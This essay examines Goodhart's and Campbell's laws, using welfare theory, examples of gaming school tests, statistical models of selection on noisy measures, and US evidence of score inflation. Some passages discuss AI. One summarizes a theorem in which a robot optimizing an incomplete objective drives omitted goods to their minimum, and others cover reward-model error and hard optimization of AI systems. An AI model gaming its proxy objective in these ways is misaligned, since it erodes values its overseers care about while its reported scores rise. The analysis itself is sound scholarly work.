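# Goodhart failures when measures of objective welfare become targets

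## Objective goods, their measures, and the laws of Campbell and Goodhart

A Goodhart failure occurs when people work to raise a number that stands in for something valuable, and the number goes up while the valuable thing does not. It is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who noticed a version of the problem in monetary policy in 1975. Donald Campbell, an American social psychologist, described a closely related problem in public administration at about the same time. Schools, hospitals and governments have this problem because nobody can observe knowledge or health directly. Officials use test scores, waiting times, blood markers or national indices instead, and they often tie money and careers to the results. Developers of AI systems face a similar difficulty when they train a system to score well on a written objective.

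Calling knowledge and health objective goods also implies that they benefit people whether or not they want them. A government that makes children attend school acts as though knowledge benefits even those who do not want to attend. Philosophers dispute this view of welfare.

### Goods that do not depend on wanting them

Parfit (1984) sorted theories of welfare into three kinds in *What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*. On hedonistic theories, the best life for a person is the happiest one. On desire-fulfilment theories, it is the life that best fulfils the person's desires. On objective list theories, some things benefit or harm a person regardless of whether that person wants them. Heathwood (2020), in *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”*, calls this the field's orthodox taxonomy and adds that the question is what is good for people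 in itself. Clean water would not go on an objective list, because it makes people better off by causing other things. A high test score is useful in the same way when it gets someone into a university.

Parfit wrote that a list of objective goods "might include" knowledge, rational activity, moral goodness, the awareness of true beauty, developing one's abilities, and having children and being a good parent to them. The bad things might include deception, betrayal, manipulation, slander, the loss of liberty or dignity, sadistic pleasure, and aesthetic pleasure in something that is in fact ugly. His shorter list near the end of the appendix includes mutual love but not parenthood, and health is on neither list.

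Desire theorists and objective list theorists can agree about every case and still disagree about why. Both may hold that it is bad for a person to live deceived, even if the person never finds out. The desire theorist thinks it is bad because the person wants not to be deceived, while the objective list theorist thinks people want not to be deceived because deception is bad for them. The difference shows when someone has strange desires. Parfit borrowed John Rawls's example of a man whose main wish is to count the blades of grass in various lawns. Suppose the man knows he could do important work in applied mathematics but prefers to count grass. A desire theorist has to allow that counting may be the better life for him, and an objective list theorist does not have to.

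Parfit did not choose among the theories, but suggested that each side may have seen half the truth. What is good for someone may be to have knowledge, love or an awareness of beauty while strongly wanting them, and either the having or the wanting alone may be worth little or nothing. Heathwood suspects that Parfit found this composite view the most attractive. If this view is right, even a perfect test of what pupils know would not measure whether they want to know it, which also matters.

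### What a list offers an institution, and what it costs

An institution that aims to fulfill people's desires can succeed either by providing what they already want or by changing their desires to match what it provides. In an example from Heathwood, a billionaire offers to move you to a city that does not appeal to you, with friends and a career you have no interest in, and supplies a pill that gradually makes you want all of them. Far more of your desires would then be fulfilled than if you had stayed at home. Heathwood accepts that the new life would be better for you, although he would refuse the offer and doubts that refusing is irrational.

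In a harsher example, Parfit imagined someone given a lifetime's supply of an addictive drug that gives no pleasure but creates an intense craving each morning. If welfare is just the sum of fulfilled desires, the first injection is a benefit, which Parfit found implausible. Heathwood disagrees, arguing that a person who craves something and gets it every day can hardly fail to enjoy it, so the case looks much like a fondness for morning coffee.

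On an objective list theory, changing what people want does not by itself raise their welfare. The billionaire's pill adds nothing to what you know, and a deceived person who has stopped minding is still deceived. This makes an objective list attractive as a target, particularly when whoever pursues it can influence people's tastes. Parfit's remedy gives some of the same protection by counting only "global" preferences, those about one's life or some part of it as a whole. The addict's global preference, for example, is to be free of the drug. But a strong enough pill could presumably change global preferences too, so the remedy protects less than a list does.

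The drawback of an objective list is that somebody has to write it. Parfit pointed out that hedonists of the sort he preferred and desire theorists need only describe what a person does or would prefer, whereas objective list theorists appeal directly to claims about value. A ministry that wants to satisfy people's desires could begin by asking them, but to secure objective goods it must first decide which goods those are, and some citizens will think it has decided wrongly.

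Someone also has to choose how to measure each good, and self-report is not always adequate. People who do not know they have been deceived cannot report it in a survey, and a pupil who has learned something false will claim to know it. In these cases the evidence has to come from outside the person, and much more of it is available for some goods than for others. Examiners have tested knowledge for centuries, for example, but it is hard to imagine a credible examination in moral goodness.

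### From knowledge to a bonus

Schooling shows how a reward comes to be attached to a good. The good is what pupils know. An education ministry cannot observe this knowledge directly, so it sets an examination and records the scores. Each score is a measure, a number that stands in for the good. At this stage little depends on the scores. A teacher may use them to find out who needs help with fractions.

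The measure becomes a target once the ministry attaches a consequence to it, for instance by withdrawing the school's funding if fewer than 70% of pupils pass. The reward is what individuals receive when the school meets the target, such as a bonus for the teacher or a renewed contract for the head.

The aim became narrower at each step. The ministry picked knowledge from the several things that schools might do for children. Parfit's list includes the development of abilities and of moral character, but here these are unlisted goods, meaning that they matter to welfare but have no measure in the target. The examiners then chose some questions from a much larger syllabus, and the ministry chose a pass mark. In the end, the teacher's bonus depends only on the score. A teacher can earn it by teaching the subject well, since pupils who know more tend to score higher, or by gaming, which means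 raising the score without raising knowledge.

Suppose a pupil knows 60% of a syllabus and sits a 40-question test drawn from it at random. The expected score is 24. If a tutor supplies the answers to ten of the questions before the test, the expected score rises to 10 plus 60% of the remaining 30, which is 28, or 70%. That reaches the pass mark, although the pupil has learned at most ten new answers from a syllabus that may contain thousands.

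### Campbell's two laws

Something similar had already happened when Campbell wrote. *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (Campbell, 1976) describes an experiment in Texarkana in which contractors taught struggling pupils with teaching machines and were paid according to each pupil's gain in test scores. An outside evaluator discovered that the contractors had taught the answers to specific items on the final test. Campbell thought that achievement tests may well be valuable indicators when teachers aim at general competence. But "when test scores become the goal of the teaching process", he wrote, they lose their value as indicators and also distort education itself. Later research has measured the first of these effects by studying score inflation, a rise in scores larger than the rise in what pupils know.

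His general statement has the same two halves. The more officials use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more likely it is "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Later writers call this Campbell's law, but Campbell rightly called it two laws, because the claims are different. The first is that officials can no longer learn from the indicator what they used to, and the second is that the activity it measures changes for the worse.

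Campbell used police work to illustrate damage to both a statistic and the process it measures. Officials in some places judged police departments by their clearance rate, the proportion of crimes solved, and applied pressure when it was low. Drawing on a 1966 study by Jerome Skolnick, Campbell described how police could raise the rate by not recording complaints, or by waiting to record them until they had solved the crimes. Skolnick also found that a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more of the department's unsolved burglaries, and believed that in many cases the burglar had not committed them. This practice distorts who goes to prison and for how long, as well as the statistic.

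The two kinds of harm can also occur separately. If a school's staff change wrong answers on pupils' exams after they are handed in, the scores become worthless but the teaching stays the same. If another school drops music and history to make room for arithmetic, its arithmetic scores rise because its pupils know more arithmetic. The measure is still accurate, but the children may be worse off. An inspector who gave both schools a second, unrewarded arithmetic test would discover the cheating but not the harm from dropping music and history.

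Campbell took his evidence for the laws seriously but called it "predominantly anecdotal". He put the laws forward "at least for the U.S. scene", though he thought Soviet experience with production quotas suggested a wider reach. In Chicago, he observed, the census had few of the elaborate precautions that protected the vote, yet people trusted it more. He thought they were right to, because jobs, money and power had long depended on votes, while officials had until recently made little political use of census counts.

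Campbell's own paper contains an example that counts against the idea that using an indicator in decisions is enough to corrupt it. He named the cost-of-living index among the indicators that already played a part in decisions, and a few pages later listed it among those that seemed "relatively immune to distortion". One plausible reason is that the index is compiled by the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which is not judged by it, whereas a school that marks its own pupils' exams produces the results it is judged by.

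### Goodhart's law and its popular wording

Goodhart came to the subject from central banking. The British authorities adopted a new approach to monetary management in 1971, and in *Problems of Monetary Management*, a reprint of his original paper, Goodhart (1984) called the experience of running it "troublesome and at times unhappy". The fullest explanation of what he had noticed is in *Goodhart's law* (2018), an unsigned, first-person web text that appears to be his. In the early 1970s, central banks increasingly tried to control inflation by setting a target for the money supply, and each country tended to pick the definition of money that had so far shown the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, partly because of the oil shock and a property boom and bust. Oddly, the breakdown seemed most extreme for whichever definition a country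 had chosen as its target.

That detail matters most. If each bank picked the relationship with the best past record, some of that record was probably luck, and one would expect the luck to fade. That should bring the chosen relationship back to the level of the others, but it does not explain why the chosen one would do worse.

Goodhart's rule was that a statistical regularity that economists have observed "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The web text describes the rule as a humorous aside based on limited observation, without deeper analysis. Goodhart has since told an interviewer, in Radix UK's *Big data*, that he is better known for "a throwaway line in a speech" than for his serious articles. The web text also says that, once a target exists, the people being regulated change their behavior to meet it. The authorities who announced the target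 want to be able to claim success, so they may tolerate manipulation that they can plainly see. An education ministry, for example, might have little wish to find out why the pass rate rose.

The dates of the two laws cause some confusion because both papers appeared more than once. Goodhart presented his at a conference in Sydney in July 1975. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the proceedings in 1976, credits the paper with the first reference to what became Goodhart's law, but many people quote the 1984 reprint. Campbell gave a version of his paper in Hungary in May 1974, and Dartmouth College's Public Affairs Center published it in a collection in 1975. The occasional paper dated December 1976 is a reprint, and Campbell (1979) is a later journal version. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, which distinguishes several ways that optimizing a metric goes wrong, Manheim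 and Garrabrant (2018) say that Campbell's law arguably came first.

The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, not Goodhart or Campbell, wrote the sentence that most people know as Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a ..." FORRT's *Goodhart's Law* notes that she was writing about examination performance. She took the idea from a 1996 chapter by Keith Hoskin, who had already turned Goodhart's remark about money into a rule about measures in general. Her article, *'Improving ratings'* (1997), is about the auditing of British universities.

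Strathern's popular version is the strongest of the three because it allows no exceptions. Goodhart wrote that regularities "tend" to collapse, and Campbell wrote that corruption grows with use, which leaves room for a target with modest stakes to do more good than harm. Strathern's sentence also covers only the loss of information. It omits Campbell's other claim, that the activity itself suffers, although she made much the same point elsewhere in the article when she wrote that audit "has a life of its own that jeopardizes the life it audits".

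### A bad measure does not discredit the good

The failure of test scores is no reason to doubt knowledge as a goal, or objective lists altogether. In the Soviet literature that Campbell cites, a nail factory judged by the weight of its output made its largest nails, and one judged by the number of items made its smallest. Nails were still worth producing even though both measures distorted what the factories made.

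People who complain that a measure has been gamed presuppose that the good it measures is real. The Texarkana contractors defended themselves by arguing that the agreed goal was, by definition, a higher score on that one test. If they had been right, there would have been no failure, since the scores went up. Most people called the episode a scandal, which implies that the pupils should have gained something the test was only meant to detect.

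An institution would face the same problem if it gave up objective goods and aimed at what people say they want or enjoy, because someone can be paid to raise satisfaction ratings too. Campbell expected that once opinion surveys decided the fate of local services, political organizations would campaign for the answers that suited them, and some would find an equivalent of stuffing the ballot box.

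## Why a measure and the good behind it come apart

The Texarkana contractors taught pupils the answers to the test, but a measure can also stop tracking the good behind it when everyone involved is honest. Manheim and Garrabrant describe four ways this can happen, and only one requires people whose aims differ from those of whoever set the target. In their basic setting, a regulator cares about a goal but can act only on a measure of it. She either accepts only options that score above some threshold or intervenes to raise the score.

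### Four routes

The regressional route arises because anyone who picks the highest scores on an inexact measure selects partly for luck rather than merit. A ministry that copies the methods of last year's top school may be copying a school that happened to get unusually able students. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the most fundamental of the four effects, since it affects every measure that contains error.

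Extremal failures begin when selection pushes a measure outside the range in which anyone checked it. In a hungry country, calories per head track health well, but a ministry that kept maximizing them would end up with an obese population. Sometimes the relationship was curved all along, and the early observations covered too narrow a range to show it. In other cases a different process takes over past some boundary, so even a perfect description of the familiar range doesn't predict what happens beyond it.

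In causal failures, the regulator's intervention breaks the link between the measure and the good. Children in homes with many books tend to learn more, but if parents' love of reading causes both, a ministry that posts books to every home may achieve little. Similarly, some drugs improve a blood marker but leave patients no better off. Manheim and Garrabrant add a subtler case, in which a teacher drills pupils in general test-taking skills. Scores on two tests may both rise, but they will probably correlate less, because the drilling has changed one of the traits that used to make the same pupils do well on both.

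The adversarial route involves other people with goals of their own. A nursing home that knows when the inspectors are coming can double its staff for the day. Manheim and Garrabrant place Campbell's law here and distinguish it from "cobra effects". The name comes from a possibly untrue story that the British in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. They define Campbell's law as people exploiting the regulator's measure to serve aims they already have, whereas in a cobra effect the regulator's reward supplies the motive. Campbell's own Texarkana example fits the cobra pattern better, since the contractors had little reason to teach test items until somebody paid them for scores.

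The ways a measure can diverge from the good behind it often occur together, but they need different responses. For example, inspections and penalties may deter cheating, but they don't correct a score that is high because of a lucky intake.

### Picking the best-looking option

The loss from the regressional route is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose an official must choose one of 1,000 health programs. Each has a true value V, which a trial measures as U = V + E, where E is error. V and E are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), so the average program is worth 0.

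Because V and E have equal variance, a high score U is on average half value and half error. More generally, the expected V is U multiplied by Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(E)). If the error had three times the standard deviation of the value, only a tenth of a score would be value, on average.

U has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 3.24. The best-looking program will therefore score about 3.24 × 1.41, or 4.6, and be worth about 2.3.

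The official who expected 4.6 will be disappointed but has not chosen badly. A program worth 2.3 is much better than a random one, and the trial results offer no better way to choose. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an article on a reference site about AI alignment, credits Garrabrant with the general point that picking the highest measure is still the best strategy when value and measure are jointly normal and positively correlated. A perfect trial would have found a program worth 3.24, so the error lowers the value of the chosen program by a little under 1, although the score overstates that value by 2.3. With a million programs to choose from, the winner would score about 6.9 and be worth about 3.4, so the program would be better but the score would overstate its value by more.

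Choosing the option with the highest estimated value is more dangerous when some options are much harder to assess than others. In Arbital's example, five actions are each worth $10, and the estimates of their value have a standard deviation of $2. Another five each lose $20, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. No estimate is biased, yet the highest one is for a losing action about nine times in ten. The usual remedy is to discount noisy estimates more heavily, but that requires knowing how noisy each one is.

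### When a few errors are huge

If errors are normally distributed, a very high score is still evidence of a good program, because a good program with a lucky trial is more likely to explain it than a mediocre program with an extremely lucky trial. This reasoning fails if the errors have a heavy tail, meaning that huge errors are rare but far more common than in a normal distribution.

Suppose 1,000 clinics report how many extra healthy days their patients gain, and most of the true figures are near 30. A clerk at one clinic types 310 instead of 31. An official who funds the top 100 clinics will mostly fund good ones, but an official who funds only the top clinic will fund the one with the typo, which is probably about average.

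*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves results for a measure that is the sum of a true value and an independent error. In one case, the true value lies between 0 and 1 and the errors follow a power law, so the probability of an error falls only as a power of its size. As selection on the measure becomes stricter, the expected true value rises, then drops sharply, and ends where it would have been without selection. If the true value also has a heavy tail, the heavier tail determines the result. When extreme true values are sufficiently more common than extreme errors, the top scores are an excellent guide to true value.

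They also derived a rough limit on how selective one can safely be when errors follow a power law. If the measure and the value correlate at 0.9, which would be good for most social statistics, selecting much less than the top half can be counterproductive. A correlation of 0.99 allows selection down to about the top 14%, and safely selecting the top 1% requires 0.99995.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) sorts outcomes into three regimes by what eventually happens to the good. In the benign regime, the correlation between measure and good falls to zero among the top scorers, but the good keeps rising toward its maximum. In the weak regime, the good stays below some level short of its maximum, and in the strong regime it falls to its minimum. The table shows one or two cases of each.

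| True value | Error | Effect of ever stricter selection | Regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Value keeps rising | Benign |
| Between 0 and 1 | Exponential | Value rises, then levels off | Weak |
| Between 0 and 1 | Power law | Value rises, then falls back to the average | Weak |
| Exponential | Power law, largest where the value is smallest | Value falls to its minimum | Strong |

In the earlier paper, El-Mhamdi and Hoang use the words differently. They call a case strong whenever the measure and the value become negatively correlated among the top scorers, so the third row counts as strong by their definition.

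The last row drops the assumption that errors are independent of value. It would describe schools if those that taught least also inflated their results most, so that the top-scoring school was one of the worst. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, a lighter tail makes the outcome worse. If the power law has a shape parameter of 3, the expected value shrinks in proportion to 1/m², where m is the threshold score. If the parameter is 4, extreme errors are rarer, but the expected value shrinks in proportion to 1/m³. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a worse case, in which stricter selection does unlimited harm even though the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of value. Checking only the average error and its spread would not reveal the problem.

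Nobody knows which regime most measures of welfare fall into, and Majka and El-Mhamdi call for studies of how common heavy tails are in practice. There is a little evidence from AI. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) found that the learned reward models they examined had errors consistent with light tails. Maier, Maier and David (2025) nevertheless argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that the strong regime is plausibly the default when developers optimize a general-purpose AI system very hard, and that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. Ministries can't locate it in advance either, because they would need to know the measure's errors, which requires observing the good itself. The claim about the default is harder to accept on present evidence, because it depends on the nature of the errors, which few people have studied.

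### Paying for one task out of two

These results concern a choice among fixed options, but teachers and doctors change what they do when their pay changes. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models an employee with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. One of its examples is the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking, speaking and writing in favor of the basic skills on the test.

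A teacher has ten hours a week to divide between arithmetic, which the state tests, and writing, which it does not. The model assumes that she is content to work up to ten hours without a bonus and finds both subjects equally tiring. On a fixed salary, she has no reason to favor either subject and will spend five hours on each if the head asks her to. Once the state pays her for arithmetic results, each hour she spends teaching writing costs her part of the bonus, so she spends all ten hours on arithmetic, even if the bonus is tiny.

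When teaching shifts from five hours in each of two subjects to ten hours in one, the harm depends on how the subjects combine to benefit pupils. If the value to pupils is the square root of the product of the hours, it falls from √(5 × 5) = 5 to √(10 × 0) = 0. If the value is the sum of the hours, it stays at 10. In an intermediate case, the value is the sum of the two square roots, so the first hours in each subject do the most good, and it falls from about 4.5 to 3.2.

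Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that when a job is worthless without the task that nobody can measure, the best contract of this type pays a fixed wage with no bonus. This holds even if the employee does not mind risk. The case for a bonus is better when the values of the goods are added together, because the bonus may also persuade the teacher to work longer. Twelve hours of arithmetic alone would be worth 12 if the values are added, which is more than she provided on a salary, but 0 if they are multiplied.

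An institution that pursues objective goods has to know both which goods to pursue and whether the value of each depends on the others, which a bare list doesn't show. Parfit, for example, suggested that knowledge may be worth little to someone who does not want it. If he was right, a school that raised its pupils' knowledge by drilling the curiosity out of them might do them little good, because the combined value of knowledge and curiosity would be close to the product of the two.

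The all-or-nothing result comes from treating the two subjects as perfect substitutes for the teacher's effort. Many teachers care about writing for its own sake and would keep teaching some of it. If preparing one subject makes the other easier to teach, the best bonus in the model for the subject the state can measure is larger. Employers can sometimes avoid the conflict by having one teacher teach arithmetic for a bonus and another teach writing for a salary.

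Holmstrom and Milgrom supported the theory with patterns in real contracts. Commercial clients often pay a builder extra for finishing on time, but homeowners who remodel rarely do, although delays are common and miserable. They think this is because commercial clients can specify and check quality, so a builder cannot rush the job by doing worse work. They acknowledge that the reason could instead be that homeowners keep changing the design, so any deadline would lapse.

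### Leaving goods off the list

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a more general theorem about what happens to goods that an objective omits. They wrote it for a person instructing a robot, but the mathematics would apply to any equally single-minded optimizer.

In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, such as health, knowledge, friendship and leisure, and more of each is always better for her. The attributes draw on shared resources, so once those are fully used, raising one attribute means lowering another. The robot's objective includes only some of the attributes. The robot keeps increasing this objective as far as possible, and nobody revises it along the way.

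They first show that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level. Suppose friendship is omitted and some of it remains. The robot could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to improve health and score higher, so the state was not final.

This need not be a disaster, because the lowest possible level of friendship may be tolerable. The main theorem gives the conditions under which it is one. Choose any level of welfare, however low. The robot will end up at or below it, whichever attributes the list includes and however the robot searches, if two conditions hold:

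- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than the chosen level. Formally, for every level of welfare, the set of feasible states at or above that level is compact.
- At least one omitted attribute is able to fall far enough.

The first condition usually holds because of diminishing returns. Each further unit of health adds less welfare for the resources it takes, until it is no longer worth the friendship sacrificed for it, but the robot continues anyway. The ten-hour teacher did no harm when value was a simple sum because an hour of arithmetic was always worth exactly as much as the hour of writing it replaced. That case does not meet the first condition, so the theorem does not apply to it.

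Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the theorem with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and total utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four values cannot add up to more than 100. If each starts at 5, the total is 20. If the objective includes only revenue and engagement, and the other two can fall to 0, revenue and engagement rise to about 7.1 each and the total drops to 14.1. In the paper's own simulation, which started with high diversity and well-being, total utility rose at first and later fell below its starting point, whichever two attributes the designers included, so anyone evaluating the system early would have judged it a success.

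The theorem assumes that lowering any attribute always frees something for the others, which is often untrue in public institutions. Some goods do not compete, as when a vaccination campaign improves both health and school attendance. An omitted good may even help to produce a listed one. Pupils who sleep badly tend to do badly in tests, so a school that cared only about scores would still have a reason to protect sleep.

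Goods that the measure omits may also have a floor. If the law requires two hours of music a week, a head teacher who wants higher arithmetic scores cannot cut music below that. The theorem describes the end point of optimization, and a ministry with a limited budget and an election in three years may never get near it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell relax two of the assumptions. If the robot must leave unchanged every attribute its objective omits, then with a suitable objective any gain in the listed attributes is a real gain, but someone has to identify everything omitted. Alternatively, the person can keep revising the objective so that it lists whatever matters most at the time. This guarantees improvement, up to a point, if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for her to react. The method fails if the robot can destroy a great deal of friendship for a trivial gain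 in health, and in the worst case her safest choice would be to switch it off immediately.

### Mistaking the measure for the good

In all these models, somebody still knows that the score is only a stand-in. *Lost in Translation* (2012) examines how managers lose sight of this. Firms often translate a broad strategy into performance measures, and managers may then act as though the measures were the strategy. Choi, Hecht and Tayler call this surrogation. An example is a head teacher who sincerely believes that a rising pass rate is the same thing as more learning.

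In two experiments, Choi and colleagues found that surrogation was most common when managers' pay depended on a single measure of a strategy, and less common when it depended on several. They had predicted this from attribute substitution, the tendency to replace a hard question with an easier one. For example, someone asked whether pupils are learning might instead answer whether their scores went up. Surrogation also persisted after the incentive had ended, which self-interest alone would not explain.

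Thinking harder may help people avoid surrogation, the mistake of treating a measure as if it were the objective it stands for. *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives* found that greater brain activity and longer response times were associated with less surrogation. This doesn't show that thinking harder prevents the mistake, because people who are less prone to it may simply take longer over such questions.

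C. Thi Nguyen, a philosopher at the University of Utah, uses the term "value capture" for a change in what people want. A person's values start out rich, subtle and still developing. An institution then offers a simplified version of them, usually a number, and the person adopts it. Someone who takes up walking for fresh air and company may end up caring about the step count. This differs from surrogation, which is mistaking the measure for the goal. A person whose values have been captured may understand the difference and still prefer the measure.

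Nguyen's own example is the ranking of philosophy journals. According to the design podcast 99% Invisible, nobody told him to care about the rankings, but everyone around him talked in those terms, and he came to assume that success in philosophy meant climbing the list. His own writing bored him so much that he nearly left the profession, but then he gave up on the metrics and followed his curiosity.

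The story opens Nguyen's 2026 book, *The Score*. According to the Tanner Humanities Center's *Scoring systems, games, and value capture, with Thi Nguyen and Scott Black*, one of the book's central questions is how scoring can make games joyful yet drain the life from institutions. Part of the answer may be that a scholar who needs a job cannot forget the rankings as easily as players can forget the score when a game ends. Martin (2026), reviewing the book for Board Game Beat, complains that Nguyen often conflates games with metrics because both keep score. He also quotes Nguyen's admission about whether people can escape somebody else's game: "I don't have a great answer here."

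Value capture works much like the billionaire's pill, so whether it harms the person depends on the theory of welfare. A scholar who gives up understanding for a high ranking, and no longer misses it, may be doing well on a desire theory but is worse off on an objective list that includes understanding. Value capture also makes the other failures harder to notice, since a town that had come to care only about test scores would have seen nothing wrong with what happened in Texarkana.

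## Test scores that rise faster than learning

Test scores in American schools are the best-documented case of a measure rising faster than what it is meant to measure. Since the 1990s, many states have rewarded or penalized schools based on their pupils' scores on a state test. The federal government gives a sample of pupils in the same states another test, the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which carries no rewards or penalties for their schools. If scores rise much faster on the state test than on NAEP, some of the rise is probably score inflation, meaning higher scores without a matching gain in learning.

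### A few questions from a large subject

Daniel Koretz, a testing expert at Harvard, compares a test to a sample of vocabulary, in an example cited by the education blog Eduwonkette (2008). A high-school pupil knows thousands of words, but a test can cover only a few dozen. A pupil who knows most of those probably knows a similar share of the others, unless a teacher has taught the words on the test.

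Teachers can do this without seeing the test in advance. Koretz argued in Education Week (2008) that the test's content, format, style or scoring only has to be somewhat predictable, and that it usually is. Texas, for example, wrote a new version of its test every year in the 1990s and released the old questions. But Klein, Hamilton and colleagues found in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (2000) that the versions were much alike in their terminology, graphics and types of question.

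*Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education* (Ho and Polikoff, 2025), a chapter in the standard handbook on educational measurement, lists reallocation and coaching among the known side effects of tests used for accountability. Without breaking any rules, a teacher can reallocate by spending more time on material the test covers and less on the rest, or coach by drilling pupils in features of the test itself, such as the way it words a question about area.

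A second test can detect both. Suppose a mathematics syllabus has 100 topics, and the state test always draws on the same 40. An audit measure (a second measure of the same good that carries no reward) draws on all 100. Pupils start out knowing half of each topic.

| What teachers do | Knowledge of the 40 tested topics | Knowledge of the other 60 | State test | Audit test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teach everything better | 50% → 55% | 50% → 55% | +5 points | +5 points |
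| Shift time to the tested topics | 50% → 65% | 50% → 45% | +15 points | +3 points |
| Drill the state test's question format | No change | No change | +5 points | No change |

In the second row, the pupils have learned a good deal about the tested topics and, on balance, slightly more mathematics. Treating the state result as a gain in mathematics as a whole would overstate that gain fivefold.

Making the test fit the curriculum more closely does not prevent inflated scores. Koretz argued that even if all 40 topics belong on the test, scores will be inflated if schools neglect other material that people assume the scores reflect. Some of the most serious cases of inflation researchers have found come from Kentucky, which had built its test around its own academic standards.

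Koretz and colleagues showed the effect without using NAEP in a 1991 experiment. They studied a large, anonymous school district that had used the same commercial test for years. When the district switched to a different test, third graders' average mathematics score fell by about half a school year, then recovered within a few years. The researchers then gave the old test to a sample of pupils, who scored about half a school year lower than earlier pupils had when the district regularly used it. A real improvement in mathematics should have raised scores on both tests, but pupils had apparently gained on the new test only as much as they had lost on the old one.

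### Kentucky and Texas against NAEP

NAEP works well as an audit because schools have little reason to coach for a test that produces no results for individual pupils or schools. Each pupil answers only a sample of the questions, so the test can cover far more of the subject than one child could get through. Trained administrators usually run it instead of the pupils' teachers.

In the early 1990s, Kentucky introduced a test called KIRIS, which measured much the same skills as NAEP, and paid schools whose scores rose enough. Between 1992 and 1994, fourth graders' reading scores on KIRIS rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation, enough to put an average pupil ahead of 77% of those tested two years earlier. *Testing Expert Sees 'Illusions of Progress' Under NCLB* (Cech, 2008) reports that NAEP scores slipped slightly over the same period. A 1998 RAND study by Koretz and Sheila Barron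 found that gains in mathematics were about four times as large on KIRIS as on NAEP.

*Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) reports a survey in which Kentucky teachers attributed their schools' initial score gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to improved knowledge or skills.

Koretz told a forum in 2008 that NAEP had shown Kentucky's gains to be "bogus". That seems fair for reading in the first two years, but too harsh for mathematics, where about a quarter of the gain also appeared on NAEP. *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* (Hoff, 1999) reports that Kentucky's fourth graders did later improve in NAEP reading, scoring significantly higher in 1998 than in 1994. The finding held up when a researcher checked whether the state had merely excluded more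 pupils with disabilities. Schools don't coach pupils for NAEP, but a change in who takes it can still distort the results. Critics have raised a similar question about Mississippi, where schools hold back weak readers before the fourth-grade test.

Pupils in Texas had to pass the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS) to finish high school, and the results affected how the state judged teachers and principals. Scores rose so fast in the 1990s that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". Klein and colleagues found that Texas pupils gained much less on NAEP. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations on TAAS, depending on the ethnic group, but by only about 0.13 to 0.15 on NAEP. Across subjects, grades and groups, the gains on TAAS were roughly two to six times as large as those on NAEP.

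Fourth-grade mathematics was a partial exception. Texas's NAEP scores in that subject rose by 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations between 1992 and 1996, well above the national increase, though its TAAS scores rose much more. In the other two comparisons Klein and colleagues made, Texas did about as well on NAEP as the rest of the country.

The gap between white and Black pupils shrank substantially on TAAS but widened slightly on NAEP. By 1998, it was about half as large on TAAS as on NAEP. A state official cited the progress on TAAS as evidence that Texas was closing the gap. Part of the difference between the tests may have arisen because TAAS was too easy for some pupils, so the best scorers had no room to improve. Klein and colleagues also thought that schools with many poor and minority pupils might have done the most test preparation.

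They had some evidence of this from 20 Texas schools, where they gave other tests to about 2,000 fifth graders a few weeks after TAAS. Pupils who did well in mathematics on TAAS tended to do well on a separate written mathematics test, with a correlation of 0.46. But the correlation between school averages was only 0.02, so a school's TAAS average was almost no help in predicting its average on the other test. On that test, schools with more poor pupils had much lower averages, as they usually do, but this pattern did not appear on TAAS.

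One possible explanation is that the schools where pupils knew least had inflated their scores most. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's models, this pattern of error does the most damage to anyone who selects the top scorers. But the 20 schools came from one part of Texas, and the researchers warned against generalizing to the rest of the state.

Klein and colleagues published their findings two weeks before the 2000 presidential election, in which the governor of Texas was a candidate. Earlier that year, another RAND team, led by David Grissmer, had praised the state's NAEP results. Grissmer's team adjusted for pupils' backgrounds and found that Texas children did well on NAEP compared with similar children in other states. This could be true even if TAAS greatly exaggerated how much Texas children were improving, though Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* treated the two reports as being in direct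 conflict.

### Which questions pupils got better at

Comparing total scores on two tests is an imprecise method. Koretz and Hamilton (2003), in *Teachers’ Responses to High-Stakes Testing and the Validity of Gains*, point out that even meaningful gains will not transfer completely to another test, because no two tests support exactly the same conclusions. They consider the comparison useful only when the disparity is very large. The disparity in Kentucky's reading scores is large enough, but a state that gained 0.2 on its own test and 0.15 on NAEP would not have a large enough one. A more sensitive method is to check which skills improved and whether they are the ones people take the scores to reflect.

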